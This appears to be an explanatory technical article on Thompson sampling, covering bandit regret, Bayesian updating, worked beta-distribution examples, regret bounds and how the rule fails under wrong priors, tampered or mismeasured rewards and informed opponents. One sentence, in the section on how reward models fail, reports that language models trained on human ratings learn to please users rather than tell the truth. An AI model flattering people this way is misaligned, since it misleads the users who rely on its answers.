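# Thompson sampling and the safety of posterior-proportional exploration when the reward model is wrong or gamed

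## Choosing actions in proportion to the chance that they are best

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain. The agent assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about how good the options are. In each round, it draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It therefore picks each option with the probability it currently assigns to that option being best, which is why the rule is also called posterior sampling or probability matching.

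The idea comes from Thompson (1933), *On the Likelihood That One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, which proposed that the share of patients who get a treatment should rise with the probability that it is the better one, so that fewer patients get the inferior treatment while evidence is still coming in. Thompson (1935), *On the Theory of Apportionment*, contrasted this with making no distinction between two treatments up to some point and then dropping one entirely. Researchers largely ignored the proposal for most of a century, though several reinvented it. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), interest revived after two papers showed that the rule performed well in experiments, and companies including Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix have since used it.

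### Bandit problems and regret

The usual setting is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a machine with several arms, each of which pays out at random around a fixed average that the gambler does not know. A pull reveals only the payout of the arm pulled. In the simplest version, every reward is 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure), and arm k succeeds with a fixed unknown probability θₖ. The arms might be advertisements, with a click as a success, or treatments, with a recovery as a success. Pulling the arm with the best record earns reward now, but the agent can only find out whether a less familiar arm is better by pulling it, which may earn less.

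Regret measures how much reward the agent loses by not knowing which arm is best. In a single round, it is the average reward of the best arm minus the average reward of the arm the agent pulled, and total regret is the sum over rounds. If the best arm succeeds 60% of the time and the other arm 50%, every pull of the other arm adds 0.1 to the regret, whether or not that pull succeeds. An agent that keeps pulling the worse arm in a fixed share of rounds has linear regret, so ten times as many rounds bring ten times the regret. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

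### From prior to posterior

The agent starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each hypothesis assigns a probability, called a likelihood, to each observation that could follow an action. After an observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the likelihood of that observation, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior. Suppose an arm succeeds with probability either 0.8 or 0.4, and the agent considers the two equally probable. After one success, the agent multiplies the two priors of 0.5 by 0.8 and 0.4, giving 0.4 and 0.2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. This posterior becomes the prior for the next round. The hypotheses, their likelihoods and the probabilities over them make up the agent's reward model.

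When an arm could have any success probability between 0 and 1, the beta distribution makes beliefs about it simple to update. Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α + β) and gets narrower as α + β grows. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, which treats all success probabilities as equally likely. A success on an arm adds one to its α, a failure adds one to its β, and the other arms' distributions do not change.

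### The algorithm

Each round of Thompson sampling on such a problem has four steps.

1. For every arm, draw one number from that arm's current beta distribution.
2. Pull the arm with the largest draw.
3. Observe the reward, 1 or 0.
4. Update the beta distribution of the arm just pulled.

The draws in step 1 are plausible success probabilities, not simulated successes and failures. Russo and colleagues warn against this common confusion. The rule is still used in this form. For example, the simulations in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) start from Beta(1,1) priors, though they also keep every arm's selection probability at 1% or higher to guarantee enough exploration.

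No step computes the probability that an arm is best, and yet the agent ends up acting on it. Write θ for the true success probabilities and θ̂ for the numbers drawn in step 1. Given the history of pulls and rewards, the posterior describes the agent's uncertainty about θ, and θ̂ comes from that same posterior. So for any arm a (leaving ties aside),

P(agent pulls a | history) = P(a is best under θ̂ | history) = P(a is best under θ | history).

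The first equality holds because the agent always pulls the arm that is best under its draw, and the second because θ̂ and θ have the same distribution given the history. For example, if three hypotheses have posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and arm B is best only under the last two, then the agent draws one of those two and pulls B with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The probability on the right-hand side is the agent's own, and whether it is accurate depends on the reward model.

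Drawing a hypothesis often takes much less computation than working out how probable each action is to be the best. Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter learning which of 184,756 possible routes to work is fastest. The agent only needs to draw one plausible travel time for each road and solve an ordinary shortest-path problem with those times. It then chooses each route with the probability that the route is fastest, without having to calculate those probabilities.

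### A worked example

Arm A has 6 successes and 4 failures, and arm B has 1 success and 1 failure. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(7,5) for A, with mean 7/12 (about 0.58), and Beta(2,2) for B, with mean 0.5. A looks better, but B's posterior is much wider and puts more probability on very high success rates.

A draw from Beta(2,2) exceeds a given number x with probability 1 − 3x² + 2x³. To find the chance that B's draw exceeds A's, put A's draw in place of x and average over its distribution. Under Beta(7,5) the average of x² is 14/39 and the average of x³ is 3/13, so

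P(B's draw exceeds A's) = 1 − 3 × 14/39 + 2 × 3/13 = 5/13.

The agent therefore pulls B with probability 5/13, about 38%, although its estimate for B is lower. Miller's *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing* (2015) derives a different closed formula that gives the same 5/13. Cook's *Exact Calculation of Beta Inequalities* (2005) restates rules from his earlier technical report for how this probability changes when any one of the four counts increases by one. These rules give the following for each possible next result.

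| Next result | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Chance of pulling B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on B | Beta(7,5) | Beta(3,2) | 7/13, or 54% |
| Failure on B | Beta(7,5) | Beta(2,3) | 3/13, or 23% |
| Success on A | Beta(8,5) | Beta(2,2) | 31/91, or 34% |
| Failure on A | Beta(7,6) | Beta(2,2) | 29/65, or 45% |

One more success on B would make it the favourite. A result on B changes the probability that B is best by about 15 percentage points, while a result on A changes it by only 4 to 6 because the agent already has ten observations of A. Before seeing a result, the agent expects no change on average. For example, it considers success and failure on B equally likely, and the resulting probabilities of 7/13 and 3/13 average to the current 5/13.

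Designers of clinical trials sometimes adjust these proportions. Cook describes a version that takes the probability that each arm is best, raises it to a power λ, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Posterior-proportional exploration is the case λ = 1. Setting λ = 1/2 gives the data less influence and would make B's share here 44%, while λ = 2 gives them more influence and would make it 28%.

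### Greedy choice, epsilon-greedy and UCB

A greedy agent takes the arm with the highest estimated mean, which in the example is always A. It can settle on a bad arm and never discover that another is better. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with success probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, starting from uniform priors. If the worst arm pays off in the first two rounds, its estimate rises well above the untried arms' 0.5. Further pulls lower it only to about 0.7, so the agent keeps choosing it. Over ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy agent's average loss per round did not fall to zero, whereas Thompson sampling had found the best arm by the end in an overwhelming majority of runs.

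An epsilon-greedy agent does the same except in a small share ε of rounds, when it picks an arm at random. With ε = 0.1 it would pull A 95% of the time and B 5%. This prevents the lock-in but spreads exploration evenly over promising and unpromising arms, and if ε never shrinks, the agent keeps making random pulls forever, so its regret is linear. In another example from Russo and colleagues, two arms have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two successes. Thompson sampling pulls them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy makes as many exploratory pulls on the second arm, which is almost certainly not the best, as on the third, about which the agent knows very little.

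UCB, short for upper confidence bound, pulls the arm whose reward could plausibly be highest. A standard version scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of β√(log t / N), where t is the round, N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, and β is a constant that the designer sets. With β = 1, the scores in round 13 of the example are 1.11 for A and 1.63 for B, so UCB pulls B with certainty and would return to A only after two more failures on B. The bonus has to shrink as the agent pulls an arm more often. Brunskill notes in *Lecture 10* (2026), from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, that a constant bonus can lead to linear regret. Adding the same number to every arm's score doesn't change their order, so the rule becomes greedy again.

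Which rule performs better in practice depends on the problem and on tuning. In a simulated recommendation system that showed 100 of 1,000 items per round, Russo and colleagues measured a cumulative regret of about 72 for Thompson sampling and 1,223 for the standard UCB rule, which fell to 115 after they tuned its bonus to that simulation. With 50 items and 10 recommendations, the tuned UCB rule had lower regret than Thompson sampling, 160 compared with 183. A live system can rarely be tuned in advance on the problem it will face, so the comparison with the untuned rule is probably closer to ordinary use.

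### The standard guarantees

For arms with fixed success probabilities, the regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved a sharp version of this for rewards of 0 and 1. They assume that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, that the agent sees each reward at once, and that it starts from uniform priors. They do not assume that the arms' true probabilities came from those priors, so the bound holds whatever the probabilities are. Write μ* for the best arm's success probability, μᵢ for that of another arm, Δᵢ for the gap between them, and d(μᵢ, μ*) for the KL divergence between the two arms' rewards, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from the other. After T rounds the main term of the bound is, up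 to a factor that can be as close to 1 as one likes,

ln T × (the sum of Δᵢ / d(μᵢ, μ*) over all the worse arms).

Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that essentially no rule can beat this rate. For two arms with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the term is about 4.9 × ln T, which is 45 after ten thousand rounds and 68 after a million. These figures leave out a constant in the full bound that does not grow with T. Picking at random would lose 500 and 50,000. When the arms are nearly equal, the logarithmic term becomes very large because telling them apart takes many pulls. Agrawal and Goyal therefore also proved a bound that does not depend on the gaps, of order √(KT ln T) for K arms, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best any rule can achieve.

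Other results bound Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, showed that with K arms, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most of order √(KT log T) for any prior, including priors under which one arm's reward carries information about another's. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the logarithm and proved a bound of 14√(KT). No algorithm can improve on this order for every prior, because for some priors every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. With ten arms and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 44,000, or 0.044 per round. At ten thousand rounds it is 0.44 per round, which is a weak guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1.

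"Any prior" is easy to misread here. The prior may have any shape, but the world has to be a draw from it, and Russo and Van Roy's proof shows where this matters. Let U(a) be any score for arm a that one can compute from the history, such as an upper confidence bound. Given the history, the arm the agent pulls and the truly best arm have the same probability distribution, so U has the same average at both. Adding one and subtracting the other changes nothing, and the expected regret in a round becomes

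average of [U(pulled arm) − true mean of pulled arm] + average of [true mean of best arm − U(best arm)].

The first part shrinks as the agent gathers data on the arms it pulls. The second is rarely positive if U is a sound upper bound. But the equation depends on the posterior being the correct distribution of the best arm given the history. If the environment was drawn from a distribution other than the prior, the pulled arm and the best arm no longer share a distribution, and the equation fails. Regret may still be small, but showing that requires a different argument.

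### How a reward model can fail

An agent can start with the wrong prior even if it considers the true hypothesis. Suppose the agent in the example had started arm B at Beta(1,5), as if it had seen four extra failures. The two real results would then give Beta(2,6), and B's share of the pulls would fall from 38% to about 6%. More pulls of B would correct the mistake, but the agent would rarely make them because of its wrong prior.

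More data does not help in the same way when none of the hypotheses is true. In the beta model, each arm has one constant success probability. If a treatment works in younger patients but fails in older ones, or an advertisement becomes less effective as people get used to it, no single value of θₖ describes the arm. The posterior can still become very narrow around some value, but this does not show that the value is right.

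Errors can also arise when the agent computes the posterior from its hypotheses. If the model understates how noisy the rewards are, every observation counts for too much and the agent becomes confident too early. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a model as complicated as a neural network, so the agent draws from an approximation. The chain of equalities above then holds only for that approximation.

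Other failures come from the feedback. Someone with a stake in arm B might change its one recorded failure to a success. The posterior becomes Beta(3,1), and the agent now pulls B with probability 10/13, or 77%, twice as often as before. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly but treats the false report as real, because its likelihood does not allow for tampering.

Even when the reports are honest, the measured reward may not be the one the designer intended. In Russo and colleagues' general description of the algorithm, the agent observes an outcome and uses a known function to turn it into a reward. It learns about outcomes but takes the function for granted. A news site that wants well-informed readers but counts clicks can learn everything about clicks without learning whether its readers are well informed. In a guest lecture included in Brunskill's slides, Wanheng Hu notes that when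 language models are trained on human ratings, raters favour answers that feel polite and agreeable, so the training optimises for pleasing the user and not necessarily for truth. All the guarantees above also assume that a bad choice loses only one round's reward and doesn't affect later rounds, but some mistakes cannot be undone.

When feedback can be false or the measure wrong, regret can be counted in either observed reward or true reward. Russo and Van Roy define regret by the true averages, and they assume that each observed reward equals the true average of the chosen arm plus noise that averages out to zero. Under that assumption, the arm with the best reports is also the best arm. The assumption fails if arm A succeeds 60% of the time and is recorded accurately, while arm B succeeds 50% of the time but a faulty counter shows 70%. The reports are still independent zeros and ones with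 fixed averages, so Agrawal and Goyal's theorem still applies to them. The agent settles on B, and its regret in observed reward grows only logarithmically. Its regret in true reward grows linearly, by 0.1 in nearly every round, which comes to almost 1,000 over ten thousand rounds.

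## What proportional choice responds to and what it ignores

An agent's errors affect its actions only through its choice rule. Whether the agent's beliefs are right or wrong, posterior-proportional exploration depends only on the probability they give each action of being the best one. Small changes in belief therefore produce only small changes in behaviour, but the size of a possible loss has no influence.

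### Small changes in belief

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, define a property that makes the first point exact. Take two agents that run the same algorithm and have seen the same history, but started from different priors. The total variation distance between their posteriors is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. The same measure applies to their probabilities of choosing each action. An algorithm is "n-Monte Carlo" if, for every pair of priors and every history,

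distance between action probabilities ≤ n × distance between posteriors.

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior and pulls the arm that is best under it, so the chance of pulling arm B is the posterior probability that B is best. The probabilities that two posteriors assign to the same event differ by at most the total variation distance between the posteriors. If two agents' posteriors are 0.02 apart by this measure, their chances of pulling B differ by at most two percentage points.

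Under greedy choice, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can change the probability of an action from 1 to 0. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B either always gives 1 or always gives 0. A greedy agent always pulls B if it assigns a probability of 50.1% to B giving 1, but always pulls A if that probability is 49.9%. The same change in beliefs only reduces the probability that Thompson sampling pulls B from 50.1% to 49.9%.

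Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024), in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private*, studied how much the agent's choices reveal about any one past reward. Their version of Thompson sampling has normally distributed beliefs and rewards between 0 and 1. After n pulls of an arm, changing one of its rewards moves the centre of its posterior by at most 1/(n + 1), while the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), so the random draw from the posterior hides much of the change. By their bound, one altered reward can change the probability of the next action by at most about 28 percentage points after a single pull of the arm, and about 4 points after 99 pulls. The protection weakens over a sequence of choices, because each new action can reveal a little more and can lead to different data. Over 100 rounds, the bound allows almost any change in the sequence of actions.

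Simchowitz and colleagues use the n-Monte Carlo property to bound how much reward an algorithm can lose when its prior is wrong. But the property measures changes in probability regardless of harm, so one extra percentage point counts the same whether the action it goes to loses a cent or a fortune.

### Indifference to the size of a loss

Suppose an agent can take a safe action with reward 0, or a gamble. It assigns a probability of 5% to the hypothesis that the gamble always has reward 1, and 95% to the hypothesis that it always has reward −100. The expected reward of gambling is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.95, so an agent that maximises expected reward in each round never gambles. Thompson sampling has a 5% chance in each round of drawing the favourable hypothesis and gambling, until a result shows which hypothesis is true. The chance that it has gambled at least once is 64% after 20 rounds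 and over 99% after 100. These figures would be the same if the possible loss were 1 or a million.

Never gambling can also lose reward, because the agent never finds out whether the gamble was good. Testing it once risks a loss of 100 for a 5% chance of gaining 1 in every remaining round, which is worth it on average if more than 1,900 rounds remain. An agent that never gambles has an average regret of 0.05 per round, or 50 over a thousand rounds and 500 over ten thousand. Thompson sampling has an average regret of about 96 in both cases, nearly all of it from the one bad test. It therefore does worse over a thousand rounds and better over ten thousand, but it gambles at the same 5% rate in both. These figures assume that the loss happens once. If the gamble could lead into a trap, the loss would grow with the number of rounds.

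The rule does control how often the agent is wrong. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average, as any other policy. A mistake is any round in which the agent doesn't choose the best arm. The theorem requires that the arms be independent under the prior and that each arm change only when the agent pulls it, and the average is over environments drawn from that prior. It confirms a conjecture that Guha and Munagala made in 2014 and proved for two arms. An early version of the language model GPT-5.6 found the proof of the full conjecture.

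If qᵢ is the probability that arm i is best, the chance of a mistake in the next round is 1 − Σqᵢ². In the gambling example this is 1 − 0.05² − 0.95² = 9.5%, just under twice the 5% chance of a mistake from always playing safe. The agent is as likely to gamble when it should have stayed safe (0.05 × 0.95) as to stay safe when it should have gambled (0.95 × 0.05), though it loses 100 by the first mistake and 1 by the second. In general, the agent pulls i when j is best exactly as often as the reverse, whichever error is worse.

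### Actions that are good but never best

An action can also be sensible without being the best under any hypothesis, and Thompson sampling gives such an action zero probability. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always pays 1 − ε, for a small ε. One of the other n arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0, and the agent considers each of the n equally likely to be the one that pays.

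For small enough ε, the Bayes-optimal agent, which plans ahead to maximize its expected total reward given its beliefs, stays with arm 1 and loses ε per round. Thompson sampling never chooses arm 1, because under every hypothesis some other arm is slightly better. It tries the other arms one by one, going through about n/2 of them before it finds the best. Over n rounds, the regret is εn for the Bayes-optimal agent and about n/2 for Thompson sampling. With a thousand unknown arms and ε = 0.01, these are 10 and 500. After finding the best arm, Thompson sampling gains only 0.01 per round over an agent that stayed with arm 1, so it needs about 50,000 rounds to make up the difference. Counting mistakes instead of regret reverses the ranking, since the Bayes-optimal agent chooses an inferior arm in every round. Because Thompson sampling chooses only actions that are best under some hypothesis,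 it also never takes an action that is useful only for the information it reveals.

Thompson sampling can keep exploring forever if there are enough arms. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider arms whose fixed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the number of arms grows without limit, there is always an untried arm that is better than all those tried so far, so Thompson sampling never repeats an arm and its average reward is 0.5 per round. Their alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling, looks for an arm that is good enough. It settles on the first arm with a reward of at least 1 − ε, which takes 1/ε tries on average. If a loss t rounds from now is weighted by αᵗ, for some α below 1, total regret is 1/(2(1 − α)) for Thompson sampling and at most 1/√(1 − α) for the alternative with a suitable ε. At α = 0.9999, these are 5,000 and at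 most 100. Russo and colleagues likewise list time pressure among the limitations of Thompson sampling, because an agent with fewer rounds left than arms should usually settle for the best arm it has tried.

How often the agent explores also depends on how the designer divides uncertainty into hypotheses, even when the agent's predictions stay the same. Suppose the designer of the gambling agent adds a third hypothesis, which makes the same predictions as the original 5% and 95% mixture, and gives it a prior of 99%. The two original hypotheses share the remaining 1% in the old proportions. The agent's predictions about every possible sequence of results are unchanged. But under the new hypothesis the gamble has an expected reward of −94.95, so in a short game the best action is to stay safe. The agent now gambles in 0.05% of rounds, down from 5%. Leike and colleagues point out that adding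 such a mixture can bring Thompson sampling as close to Bayes-optimal behaviour as one likes.

### Bringing the stakes back in

Designers can make the rule respond to losses by using more than one draw. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a family of rules that draw k hypotheses from the posterior and combine them, and show that every rule in the family is k-Monte Carlo. One such rule averages each arm's value over the k draws and picks the arm with the highest average. In the gambling example with k = 2, an unfavourable draw outweighs a favourable one, so the agent gambles only if both are favourable, which happens in 0.25% of rounds. With more draws, the rule gets closer to greedy choice, and the bound on its sensitivity to small changes in belief gets weaker.

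Another rule in the family takes the arm with the single highest draw. With k = 2, it gambles whenever at least one draw is favourable, which happens in 9.75% of rounds. Both two-draw rules satisfy the same stability bound, although one gambles 39 times as often as the other, so the bound cannot be used to infer how cautious a rule is.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more cautious variant, which makes many draws for each arm and scores the arm by the average of its worst draws, a measure known as conditional value at risk. If the score uses the worst tenth, and there are enough draws that chance matters little, the agent gambles only once the probability of losing 100 is below about 0.1%. A plain average would allow it below about 1%. This caution reduces exploration. At the original 95%, the cautious agent never gambles, so it never sees the result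 that could change its estimate.

### Troll bridge and informed opponents

An agent is also vulnerable if someone can tell when it is exploring, because that person can interfere with what it learns. One version of the troll bridge problem, a puzzle from decision theory, illustrates this. In *passing troll bridge*, the agent gets 0.5 for staying on the near side and 1 for crossing the bridge. But if it crosses as an exploratory step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

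An epsilon-greedy agent that initially rates crossing below staying will cross only in its random rounds. The troll destroys the bridge every time, so the agent's estimate for crossing stays low and it never learns that a deliberate crossing would have been safe. UCB has no random rounds, but a troll can watch for crossings made only because of the uncertainty bonus.

*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes the original problem, in which an agent reasons about its own decisions by proof. The agent has a rule that makes it take any action it becomes certain it won't take. This rule keeps its expectations about every action meaningful, much as random exploration does. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the rule. The agent can then show that if it could prove crossing was bad, it would cross only because of the rule, so crossing would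 be bad. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent therefore proves that crossing is bad and refuses to cross, even if the damage would be tiny. A learning version may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof.

*passing troll bridge* modifies one such learning agent so that it probably does learn to cross, but calls the fix a hack and suggests that the true solution would drop exploration steps altogether. Thompson sampling already seems to have no separate exploration steps, because it makes every choice by drawing a hypothesis and taking the best action under it.

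That defence works only against a troll that needs exploratory steps to be labelled. A troll that knows the agent's beliefs can class a crossing as exploratory whenever staying has the higher expected reward, and destroy the bridge. Suppose staying gives a certain reward of 0.5 and the agent's belief about the chance of a safe crossing is Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3. The agent crosses if its draw exceeds 0.5, which happens 25% of the time. The troll destroys the bridge on the first crossing, the belief becomes Beta(1,3), and the chance of crossing falls to 12.5%. Each further failed crossing halves it again. An agent that starts at Beta(2,1) has a mean of 2/3, so the troll leaves the bridge standing. This agent crosses 75% of the time at first, and its successes soon make crossing almost certain. The troll can work out the posterior from the agent's prior and history, so it does not need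 to predict individual draws.

*Troll Bridge* makes a similar observation about ordinary reinforcement learners, which can cross the bridge if their initial expectation is high enough. The post treats them as a "non-example" because there is nothing wrong with an agent's reasoning if it avoids an action that has failed every time. But the result for Thompson sampling is still a failure to learn, and it depends on the prior in the same way.

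*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) describes a game in which an informed opponent can keep Thompson sampling from learning without reacting to it. Each player picks one of two options, and the agent receives the following payoffs from the opponent.

| | Agent picks 1 | Agent picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent picks 1 | r | 0 |
| Opponent picks 2 | 0 | −1 |

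The true value of r is 1, but the agent considers 1 and −1 equally likely. The opponent knows r and always picks its second option, which is its best strategy when r = 1. The agent should always pick its first option, which would give it 0. It does so when it draws r = 1 from its posterior, but when it draws r = −1, it mixes its two options equally because that is the best strategy for that value. On average, it picks its second option in a quarter of rounds and loses 1 each time. The opponent never picks the option whose payoff would reveal r, so the posterior stays at one half and regret keeps growing by an average of 0.25 per round.

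In the same game, a UCB agent would act on the highest plausible value of r and always pick the first option. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that their UCB version has sublinear regret against any opponent. Thompson sampling's random draws are sometimes too pessimistic, and in those rounds the informed opponent gains while the agent learns nothing. With a single player, a round with high regret also gives information about the best action, but an opponent can prevent this. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) finds the same kind of linear regret in another two-by-two game, against an opponent who responds optimally to the agent's strategy. It replaces the ordinary draws with optimistic ones.

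### Why match the probabilities at all?

One argument for matching probabilities starts from how to average over hypotheses. Let qₐ be the posterior probability that action a is best, and let pₐ be the probability that the agent takes it. If a is best, the agent chooses correctly with probability pₐ. The ordinary average of this probability over the agent's beliefs is Σ qₐpₐ. The agent maximises this average by always taking the action with the highest qₐ, which rules out exploration.

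The geometric average multiplies the chances together, each raised to the power of its weight:

∏ pₐ^(qₐ), or equivalently, maximise Σ qₐ log pₐ.

The sum of logarithms is largest when pₐ = qₐ for every action, which is posterior-proportional exploration. Any other choice lowers the sum by Σ qₐ log(qₐ/pₐ), the KL divergence of the agent's action probabilities p from its beliefs q, which is never negative. If q is 60% for one action and 40% for the other, always taking the first action gives an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric average of 0, because the agent has no chance of being right if the second is best. Matching p to q gives an ordinary average of 0.52 and a geometric average of about 0.51. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both.

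The derivation explains why the rule keeps exploring. A geometric average is zero if the agent never selects an action that has a positive chance of being best. The derivation also gives one reason to welcome the rule's indifference to stakes. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of one in ten thousand predicts a reward of a billion for an action that otherwise has a reward of -1. An expected-value maximiser takes that action every time, so anyone who can plant such a hypothesis can control the maximiser. An agent using proportional choice acts on the hypothesis in one round in ten thousand, however large the predicted reward.

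The derivation reduces each hypothesis to its best action before averaging, which discards the sizes of the rewards, so it doesn't show that the rule earns the most reward. It also leaves open which uncertainty belongs inside a hypothesis, where the agent averages rewards in the ordinary way, and which belongs between hypotheses. Much can depend on this choice, as the gambling agent with the added mixture shows. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) had already derived the same rule by minimising an expected KL divergence from the behaviour that suits the true environment. It allows the result to be read either as a new standard of optimal behaviour or as a heuristic approximation to Bayes-optimal control. The examples above support the second reading, because the Bayes-optimal agent earns more on average whenever the two methods differ.

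### How the randomness fades

The agent's choices become less random as its posterior concentrates, and the designer doesn't have to schedule this. Suppose two arms have succeeded in 60% and 50% of their pulls, and the agent started from uniform priors. With ten pulls of each, it chooses the second arm about a third of the time. With a hundred pulls of each, it does so about 8% of the time, and with a thousand, only a few times in a million.

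Exploration fades as the agent grows more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. In the game against the informed opponent, the posterior never changes, so the agent keeps choosing randomly and losing reward. With a faulty counter like the one described earlier, exploration fades as quickly as it would with an accurate one, even though the agent is settling on the wrong arm.

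## Starting from a wrong prior

If one of the agent's hypotheses is true and only the starting probabilities are wrong, the agent may rarely collect the data that would correct them, as in the earlier example of an arm that started at Beta(1,5). How much reward it loses depends on how wrong the prior is and how many rounds the agent has.

### A grain of truth

A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero. This is usually enough in the long run, because the prior only sets the starting odds between two hypotheses, while every informative observation changes them. As Simchowitz and colleagues explain, an agent with a very large number of rounds should therefore end up choosing the best action even if its prior gave the truth a tiny probability.

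An example adapted from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) shows how long this can take. A safe arm has a known success rate of 1/2. A risky arm has a success rate of either 3/4 or 1/4. The true rate is 3/4, but the agent gives this a prior probability of one in a million.

An observer with the same prior who saw the risky arm's result in every round would soon change their mind. Each success triples the odds in favour of a 3/4 success rate, and each failure divides them by three. Because three in four results are successes, the odds typically become even after about 25 results.

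The agent pulls the better arm only when it draws the favourable hypothesis, and it sees a result only when it pulls that arm. The first pull takes a million rounds on average. The wait for the next pull averages about 333,000 rounds after a success and about three million after a failure. Success has a 3/4 chance and failure a 1/4 chance, so the average wait for the second pull is again a million rounds. In a game of ten thousand rounds, the agent has a 99% chance of never trying the better arm. If it never does, it loses 0.25 per round, or 2,500 in total.

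Many tasks are much shorter. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. The long-run argument doesn't apply there, even if the prior is only slightly wrong.

### How far a small error spreads

For short games, Simchowitz and colleagues compare two Thompson sampling agents. One has the correct prior, meaning that its probabilities match how often each environment occurs. The other has a prior at total variation distance ε from the correct one. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the game lasts H rounds, the agents' expected total rewards differ by at most

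2H²ε.

The bound holds for any number of arms and any shape of prior. The proof follows both agents through the same environment.

1. As long as the agents have the same history, one can pair their random choices so that they differ no more often than the distance between their action probabilities.
2. For Thompson sampling, this distance is at most the distance between the posteriors.
3. Averaged over the histories that the correctly informed agent encounters, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2ε.

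The third step is the least obvious, because a single history can make the two posteriors very different. Suppose the correct prior gives some hypothesis a probability of 1% and the other prior gives it almost none. An observation that strongly favours this hypothesis can make the agent with the correct prior nearly certain of it while the other agent still doubts it. But such observations are rare, so the average difference between the posteriors stays small.

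The agents therefore diverge with probability at most 2ε in each round, or 2Hε over the whole game. After they diverge, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per round, or H in total, so their expected total rewards differ by at most 2H²ε.

With ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 2 out of a possible 10 over ten rounds. Over 50 rounds it is 50, the maximum possible reward, so the bound gives no information from that point on. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the possible reward over a thousand rounds, ε must be no more than 1 in 200,000.

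Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For long games with many more arms than rounds, and for ε far below 1/H, there are pairs of priors for which using the wrong one loses almost H²ε/2 in reward. A loss of this size arises if each round adds a chance ε of missing a discovery that would have yielded a reward of 1 in every remaining round, because ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) is about H²ε/2. For a thousand rounds and ε = 0.00001, the worst-case loss is therefore between about 5 and 20, out of a possible 1,000. The loss can thus grow with the square of the number of rounds, but the lower bound covers only cases in which it is still a small part of the total, so it does not show that a 1% error ruins a long game.

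One remedy is to learn the prior from earlier tasks of the same kind. In a simulation with six arms and ten-round tasks, an agent that used 5,000 tasks to estimate both the arms' averages and the correlations between them did about as well as one with the correct prior. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward. For beta priors, the number of tasks needed to get within a distance ε of the correct prior grows as 1/ε². To keep the bound on total loss fixed, ε must shrink as 1/H², where H is the number of rounds in a task, so a task twice as long needs sixteen times as many earlier tasks.

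### How much weight the truth starts with

A guarantee that averages over environments can allow a large loss in a rare one. Bubeck and Liu's Bayesian bound of 14√(KT) applies to regret averaged over the prior, so regret in an environment with prior probability p could be as high as 14√(KT)/p without violating the bound. With two arms, ten thousand rounds and p = 1%, this is about 198,000, far more than the agent could lose.

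In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) analyze how regret in the true environment depends on p, the prior probability of the true hypothesis, in a problem with two arms and two hypotheses. Worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1, and they construct problems that reach both rates. Regret always falls as p rises.

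Over ten thousand rounds, √(T/p) is 1,000 for p = 1%, while √((1 − p)T) is 10 for p = 99%. These figures leave out the constants, which are very loose. For p = 1%, the proofs put worst-case regret between 4 and over a million. But they do establish the scaling. When p is small, making it a hundred times smaller raises worst-case regret tenfold.

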